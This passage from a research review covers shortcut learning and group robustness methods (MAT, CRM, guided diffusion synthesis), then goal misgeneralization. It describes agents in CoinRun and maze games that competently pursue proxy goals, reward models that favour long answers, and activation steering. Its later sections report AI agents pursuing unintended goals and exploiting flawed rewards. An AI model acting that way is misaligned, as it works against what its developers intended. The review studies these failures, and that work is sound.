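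The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's prediction on each Waterbirds training image depended on having trained on that image. After ERM, the dependence was stronger for minority images than for majority images. After MAT, it was weaker overall and similar for both groups.

MAT replaces the usual loss with

$$-\log\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x)+\log \bar p(x)\big)_y,$$

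where $f(x)$ is the vector of logits and $\bar p(x)$ contains the class probabilities from the XRM twin that did not train on $x$, corrected for how often its predictions match each true label. Suppose there are two classes and the new network starts with all its logits at zero. If $\bar p$ gives the right label 0.9, the shifted prediction is already 0.9 and the gradient factor is 0.1. If $\bar p$ gives the right label only 0.1, the factor is 0.9, so this example has nine times as much influence on the logits. The shift already supplies what the spurious feature can predict, which leaves the network to learn the rest. At test time the network uses $f(x)$ alone.

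The paper argues that shifting logits is more robust than reweighting, which in long training runs reaches the same widest-margin boundary as ERM. The shift in its demonstration does lead to a different boundary, but that shift grows in proportion to the model's weights, while MAT's shift is fixed for each example. When margins are large, adding a fixed number to an example's margin has the same effect as multiplying its loss by a constant, which is reweighting. The demonstration therefore does not establish the advantage for MAT, which also relies on early stopping.

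The results are close to XRM's. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. None of the methods uses human group labels in training, and the last column shows how MAT benefits from using them in validation.

| Dataset | ERM | XRM with GroupDRO | MAT | MAT, labelled validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 54.3 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
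| CivilComments | 67.2 | 72.2 | 68.1 | 74.0 |

Without group labels, MAT averages 79.8% and XRM 80.4%. The differences on CelebA and MultiNLI are about the size of the noise, but MAT trails by more on CivilComments. That gap disappears when MAT has a labelled validation set, so it comes from model selection. MAT also shares XRM's assumption that the feature learned fastest is the spurious one, since its shifts come from the same twin networks.

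All these scores come from the methods' own developers. *ProME* (2026), which proposes another way to infer groups, lists XRM with GroupDRO as a baseline. But it describes its table as "reported rather than controlled comparisons", so the table isn't an independent test.

Memorization is not always harmful. Bayat and colleagues distinguish three kinds, using a regression task in which the training targets contain random errors:

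- In good memorization, the network learns the true function and uses weak example-specific features to absorb the errors. Its predictions have sharp spikes at the training points but are accurate elsewhere.
- In bad memorization, the example-specific features are stronger, and the network relies on them instead of fully learning the function. This is the kind that MAT targets.
- In ugly memorization, there are no example-specific features. The network can fit the errors only by bending the function itself, and it predicts badly everywhere.

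In the theorem, removing the noise solves the problem, but the theorem assumes correct labels, which the core feature can explain completely. The last case therefore does not contradict it.

### Generating examples for rare groups

XRM and MAT can only make better use of existing data. If a group has just a few images, another option is to generate more. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, do this with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. They first train a classifier on the real images and then use it to steer each step in the direction

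$$\nabla_x\log p(x)+\gamma\,\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)+\omega\,\nabla_x H(f(x)).$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\omega$ set the strength of the guidance. The first term keeps the image realistic and the second keeps it in class $y$. The third raises the entropy $H$ of the classifier's prediction, which is highest when the classifier is most uncertain. The resulting image is hard for the classifier but should still show the right class. A new classifier then trains on both the real and generated images.

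Text prompts alone can produce images of the wrong object. For the ImageNet class "carpenter's plane", the diffusion model generated wooden aeroplanes. The researchers therefore also gave the model a real image of the class, and randomly deleted parts of that image's numerical representation so that the outputs would vary.

They tested the method on NICO++, which has 60 classes of animals and objects in six contexts, such as grass or water. Its groups have between 0 and 811 training images each, and about 229,000 generated images brought them all up to 811. Worst-group accuracy was 35.0% for ERM, 32.7% with images generated from text prompts alone, and 49.2% with the full method. Average accuracy was 85.3% for both ERM and the full method.

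So filling the gaps with ordinary generated images did not help. The comparison doesn't show how much the classifier's feedback contributed, because the full method also uses real images as prompts. An experiment on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, tested the feedback separately. Adding entropy feedback to the other components raised validation accuracy from 60.2% to 65.7% overall, and from 54.8% to 57.7% on the rarest classes. The images made with this feedback were more useful for training even though they were less like real ones by a standard measure.

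The method can only produce the kinds of images that the diffusion model has learned to generate. It also requires someone to identify which groups have too few images, and on NICO++ the prompts name both the class and the context, so it cannot correct for a spurious feature that nobody has noticed.

The 2023 method uses feedback from the classifier only once. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, Deliberate Practice, which generates new difficult images whenever validation accuracy stops improving. Classifiers trained only on generated images outperformed earlier work on ImageNet with one eighth as many images. This result tests the efficient use of synthetic data, not robustness to a particular spurious feature.

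### Compositional Risk Minimization: combinations absent from training

Reweighting can't help if a group is missing altogether, because there are no examples to reweight. Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM), from the 2024 paper of the same name by Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, infers what the missing group should look like from the other groups. For example, if four clusters of points sit at the corners of a square, with one attribute setting the horizontal position and the other the vertical position, the location of the fourth cluster can be worked out from the other three.

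CRM assumes that the attributes combine in a similar way in real data. For a class $y$ and an attribute $a$, it models the probability of an input as

$$p(x\mid y,a)=\frac{1}{Z(y,a)}\exp\big(-E_1(x,y)-E_2(x,a)\big).$$

Each energy $E$ is low when $x$ fits the corresponding attribute, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that Waterbirds had no waterbirds on land. Writing $E(\cdot,\cdot)$ for the sum of the two energies, we have

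$$E(\text{water},\text{land})=E(\text{water},\text{water})-E(\text{land},\text{water})+E(\text{land},\text{land}),$$

where the first word in each pair is the type of bird and the second is the background. All three terms on the right come from groups that the model has seen.

The training has two steps. CRM first trains a classifier to predict the class and the attribute together, with the logits

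$$-E_1(x,y)-E_2(x,a)+\log p(y,a)-B(y,a),$$

where $p(y,a)$ is the group's share of the training data and $B$ is a learned correction that stands in for $\log Z$. It then replaces the training shares with equal shares for all groups, including the missing ones, and recomputes $B$ from an average over the training examples. This second step is essential. With the originally learned corrections, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.8% to 58.9%.

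Mahajan and colleagues proved that if the additive assumption holds and the first classifier is perfect, CRM gives the correct probabilities for every combination that is a weighted sum of observed combinations, where the weights can be negative but must sum to one. They also proved that extrapolation beyond this set is impossible in general. For $m$ attributes with $d$ values each, $2c(md+d\log d)$ randomly chosen combinations are enough for the set to include all $d^m$ combinations with probability above $1-1/c$, if $d$ is large. If the formula already holds for ten attributes with ten values each, about 2,500 of the ten billion combinations would be enough with 90% probability.

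To test CRM, the researchers removed one group at a time from the training and validation sets but kept it in the test set. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over the choice of missing group. Logit correction is an earlier method that adjusts the logits for unequal group sizes.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | Logit correction | CRM | CRM, no group missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
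| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 42.3 | 75.5 | 78.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 39.0 | 67.8 | 57.4 | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| MetaShift | 60.5 | 63.8 | 68.2 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| MultiNLI | 7.5 | 34.3 | 54.3 | 58.7 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.9 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 70.0 |

CRM's largest lead is 14 points, on CelebA, and it grew to 28.9 points when the researchers added three more spurious attributes. On NICO++, which has 360 possible groups, CRM reached 40.3% and GroupDRO 36.7%, a difference smaller than CRM's standard error of 4.3 points. When no group is missing, CRM has no consistent advantage, and GroupDRO scores slightly higher on Waterbirds (87.3%) and CelebA (91.0%).

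CRM needs a label for every attribute of every training example, and each value of an attribute must appear somewhere in training. It could handle waterbirds on land without training examples of that combination, but not waterbirds in a desert if no training image shows a desert. Mahajan and colleagues suggest inferring the attribute labels with methods like XRM, though CRM would then also depend on XRM's assumption about which feature is spurious.

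## What the work implies for AI systems that learn the wrong goal

An image classifier that relies on a spurious feature can mislabel an image, but a system that takes actions can do more damage because it may use everything else it has learned to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, call it goal misgeneralization when a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal.

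### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations, using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

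The reward was correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization reduced it further. The researchers also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that, so the coin probably had some influence on them.

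Three maze games gave related results:

- An agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but only once the region was quite large.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
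- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. With twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, extends the idea to learning systems in general. It defines goal misgeneralization by behaviour, so a system does not need to represent a goal internally to show it. It also distinguishes the problem from specification gaming, in which the system exploits a flaw in the reward its designers chose.

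### From spurious features to wrong goals

Pezeshki does not appear to have publicly applied his shortcut research to the goals that AI systems learn. Langosco and colleagues, writing about goal misgeneralization, note that it can resemble a classifier's use of unreliable features. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback.

Similarities in the training signal partly support the comparison. The CoinRun agent has two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. Training scales each update of the actor by roughly the difference between the reward it obtained and the reward the critic predicted. Once running right brings the coin every time and the critic predicts this, the difference is close to zero, so little signal remains to teach the agent about coins. Gradient starvation has a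 similar result, though there the signal fades because the classifier already predicts the right labels with high confidence.

No method could tell from the pooled data of two Colored MNIST versions whether shape or colour was the core feature. Similarly, levels that always have the coin at the end fit both goals, getting the coin and reaching the end, equally well, so the learning algorithm's own tendencies determine which one is learned. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on alignment, argues more broadly from learning theory, which predicts that training can sometimes favour a simple, less accurate model over a complex, accurate one. Because human values are complex, the paper argues, many sets of training data may lead to simplistic and dangerous substitutes.

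The 2% result may also be partly due to memorization. Standard training often fails on the 5% of Waterbirds images in which the bird does not match the background, and according to the theory behind MAT, this happens because networks memorize such exceptions. CoinRun generates varied levels so that agents cannot succeed by memorizing a few. If this accounts for the difference, a few exceptions can correct a wrong goal only if the agent cannot memorize them. However, the two experiments differ in many other ways, and the CoinRun study did not test this explanation.

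An example in *Goal Misgeneralization* is closer to gradient starvation than CoinRun is. An agent in a small grid world collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. After training on short episodes, in which monsters are usually present, it keeps collecting shields when the monsters are gone. The training data contained information that distinguishes the two goals, but the agent did not use it.

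One reason the work may not apply to these systems is that its theorems on gradient starvation and memorization cover only linear or linearized classifiers trained on fixed data, while a reinforcement learning agent changes its own data as it improves. In another example from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent earns rewards for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. As the agent gets better at chopping, it cuts down the whole forest, so its own progress causes the distribution shift.

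A model can also use a feature to make predictions without having that feature as its goal, and CoinRun provides good evidence of this. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the game. It predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to use the end wall as a shortcut. The researchers then made the wall permeable, and in all 114 trials the actor ran through it and kept going right. If the actor had shared the critic's shortcut, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Someone who had correctly identified the critic's spurious feature would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

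The same paper tests whether behaviour is goal-directed by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, either that the agent is pursuing a goal or that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere. The method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it has no obvious application to a classifier, which produces a label rather than a path.

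Alignment researchers disagree about how common the problem is. In a discussion of *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, one participant recalled a test in which a language model sometimes made up facts but mostly behaved strangely, without competently pursuing a wrong goal. The participant accepted that competent misgeneralization was not the default for systems at the time, but did not expect this to hold for more capable ones. A commenter on *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* thought weak versions were happening "all the time", from toy experiments to commercial products. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Waterbirds is an example if any reliance on a proxy counts, but not if the system has to pursue something competently.

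A theory of shortcuts would be most useful to alignment if it could predict which proxy an agent will learn. The appendices to an essay on AI takeover risk, on the blog Cold Takes, describe such a test. Researchers would take a model that can recognize red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead, because gradient descent more naturally produces that goal. Many such results in different domains would considerably change the author's views. Feature strength, as defined in the gradient starvation theory, might make these predictions possible. Training CoinRun agents with spectral decoupling would be another direct test, since the penalty should help preserve the coin's weak influence.

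### Shortcuts in language models

The theory applies more directly to reward models, which developers use to train language models on human preferences. A reward model gives each answer a score $r$. For a pair of answers in which people preferred the first, the usual loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}\right).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss from the gradient starvation theory, with $r_1-r_2$ as the margin. If people usually prefer the longer of two answers, length could therefore take away much of the signal for learning what makes an answer good. A language model trained on those scores would write long answers. The theory fits this case best, but it is specification gaming and not strictly goal misgeneralization, because the reward itself is wrong.

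Shortcuts can also arise when the reward is correct but covers only the final answer. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this mathematically for language models trained by reinforcement learning. In their framework, training favours a simple spurious cue over real reasoning whenever the cue can replace the reasoning throughout the training data. Their bound on performance in new situations depends on the range of meanings the data cover, not on the number of examples. In CoinRun, for example, more levels with the coin on the right would not have helped, but a few with the coin elsewhere did. Chen and colleagues also show that rewarding each reasoning step can rule out the shortcut. These results are theoretical, and their relevance to a particular model depends on whether its training data meet the assumptions.

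Experiments confirm that language models learn spurious correlations. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two models with about a billion parameters each to classify the sentiment of sentences, and made capitalization predict the label. When 99% of the training examples contained this shortcut, Llama 3.2 scored 49.0% on clean test data, no better than guessing, and Gemma 3 scored 60.2%. Without the shortcut, they scored 93.2% and 91.8%.

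Singh also looked for the direction in each model's internal activity that best predicted the label and the one that best predicted the shortcut. The more closely the two lined up in the deeper layers, the worse the model did without the shortcut. Penalizing this overlap helped substantially with capitalization and with a natural shortcut based on shared words. It hardly helped with a third shortcut, a speaker's name placed before the text, because those directions were already almost perpendicular. A model can evidently rely on a shortcut even when it represents the shortcut and the real task separately.

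Larger models also learn spurious correlations. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that models can learn to associate a question's grammatical pattern (its sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech) with its subject so strongly that the association overrides what the words mean. In OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters trained on artificial data, this correlation lowered performance on questions about entities (mean 0.51 ± 0.06). The effect also appeared in OLMo-2-7B, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o on part of an existing instruction dataset. Such correlations can also make a model's refusals less reliable.

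These studies show that reliance on features that merely accompany the right answer, the first step of the argument, extends well beyond image classifiers, but none of them shows a language model pursuing a wrong goal.

### Pretraining on summaries of the future

Pezeshki's work on language models includes a direct application of gradient starvation. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (2026, first released in October 2025), Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, including Pezeshki, argue that ordinary pretraining encourages shortcuts. A language model learns to predict each token of a text from the correct tokens before it, a practice called teacher forcing. These tokens can make the next one easy to predict without any plan for the rest of the text.

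Their first test uses a graph in which several separate paths start from one point. The model receives a list of all the connections, the start and a destination, and has to write out the path between them. After the first step, it can find each next point by looking up the previous one in the list. Only the first step requires working out which path leads to the destination. Once the model has learned the lookup, almost all the training signal disappears, an effect for which they cite the 2021 theory. With two paths, a model that knows only the lookup has to guess the first step and will be wrong about half the time. It may then follow that path without error to the wrong endpoint, a failure closer to the CoinRun agent's than misclassifying a bird is.

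The proposed remedy, future summary prediction, trains the model to predict a summary of the upcoming text at each position, as well as the next token. The simplest summary is an unordered list of the tokens that will appear. With it, small models solved every test graph with paths of length 6 and 8. Models trained on the next token alone fitted the training data perfectly but did poorly on new graphs. Multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict further individual tokens, did worse on the longer paths than on the shorter ones, and didn't solve the longer ones even with four additional tokens.

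A list of all future tokens includes much that the model cannot foresee. The main version of the method therefore learns its summaries. A second language model reads the text from right to left, and the first model learns to match its internal state:

$$\big\|A(x_{\le t})-h(x_{\ge t+2})\big\|^2.$$

Here $A$ is the first model's prediction from the text up to position $t$, and $h$ is the second model's state after reading backwards from the end to position $t+2$. In another artificial task, where much of the future text was unrelated to the current part, these learned summaries consistently sped up training. The simple lists stopped helping once a sequence had more than six unrelated parts.

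The researchers then pretrained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The table gives their scores as percentages. The two ARC tests cover science, GSM8K and MATH cover mathematics, and MBPP and HumanEval+ cover programming. In mathematics and programming, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

| Test | Next token | Multi-token | DeepSeek's multi-token method | Learned summary |
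|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| MBPP | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

The gains in mathematics that the paper emphasizes are over multi-token prediction. Compared with plain next-token prediction, the learned summaries score about a point lower on GSM8K and a point higher on MATH, where the difference is smaller than the standard error. The improvements on ARC and in programming are clearer, though multi-token prediction does equally well on HumanEval+. In models with 3 billion parameters, DeepSeek's method did better on most tests.

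Training the backward model also roughly doubles the computation, and the comparison does not give the other methods the same budget. The paper's justification is that data are now scarcer than computing power. The results show that the extra task can be useful at scale, but not that it works there by preventing gradient starvation, since only the artificial graph task isolates the shortcut.

### Sparse activation steering and Pezeshki's view of alignment

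Pezeshki's clearest public statement about alignment is the opening sentence of *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* (Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2025), which he wrote with four co-authors. They call guiding language models towards desired behaviour at test time "a key challenge in AI alignment". The sentence is about controlling a finished model, and doesn't cover whether training gives models goals of their own or how dangerous AI might become.

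Their method builds on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model processes a prompt, its layers produce lists of numbers called activations. Adding a suitable vector to these activations can make a behaviour more or less likely. But a model stores many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and a vector meant to change one may also change others.

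Sparse activation steering separates the concepts in a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list, in which only a few entries are active at a time, and then converts the list back. Ideally, each entry stands for a single concept. The researchers find the entries specific to a behaviour by comparing pairs of prompts, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. They then steer the model by strengthening or weakening those entries.

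On Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, Bayat and colleagues found that this worked about as well as steering the original activations. This result is more modest than the "finer-grained control" in the abstract of the February 2025 preprint. The advantages they report are that the sparse vectors are easier to interpret and combine, and that larger autoencoders need fewer active entries for each behaviour.

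Other researchers have reported less encouraging results for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used their benchmark AxBench to compare steering methods on two Gemma 2 models. Telling the model what to do in the prompt worked better than every other method, fine-tuning came second, and sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that strengthening the entries linked to refusal made a model safer but lowered its scores on several unrelated benchmarks, even for harmless prompts.

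Steering could in principle correct a model that has learned the wrong goal, but it needs pairs of prompts that contrast the wanted and unwanted behaviour. For the CoinRun agent, the equivalent would be scenes in which the coin is not at the end of the level. Anyone who thought to make those scenes could also add them to the training data, where a 2% share made a large difference.
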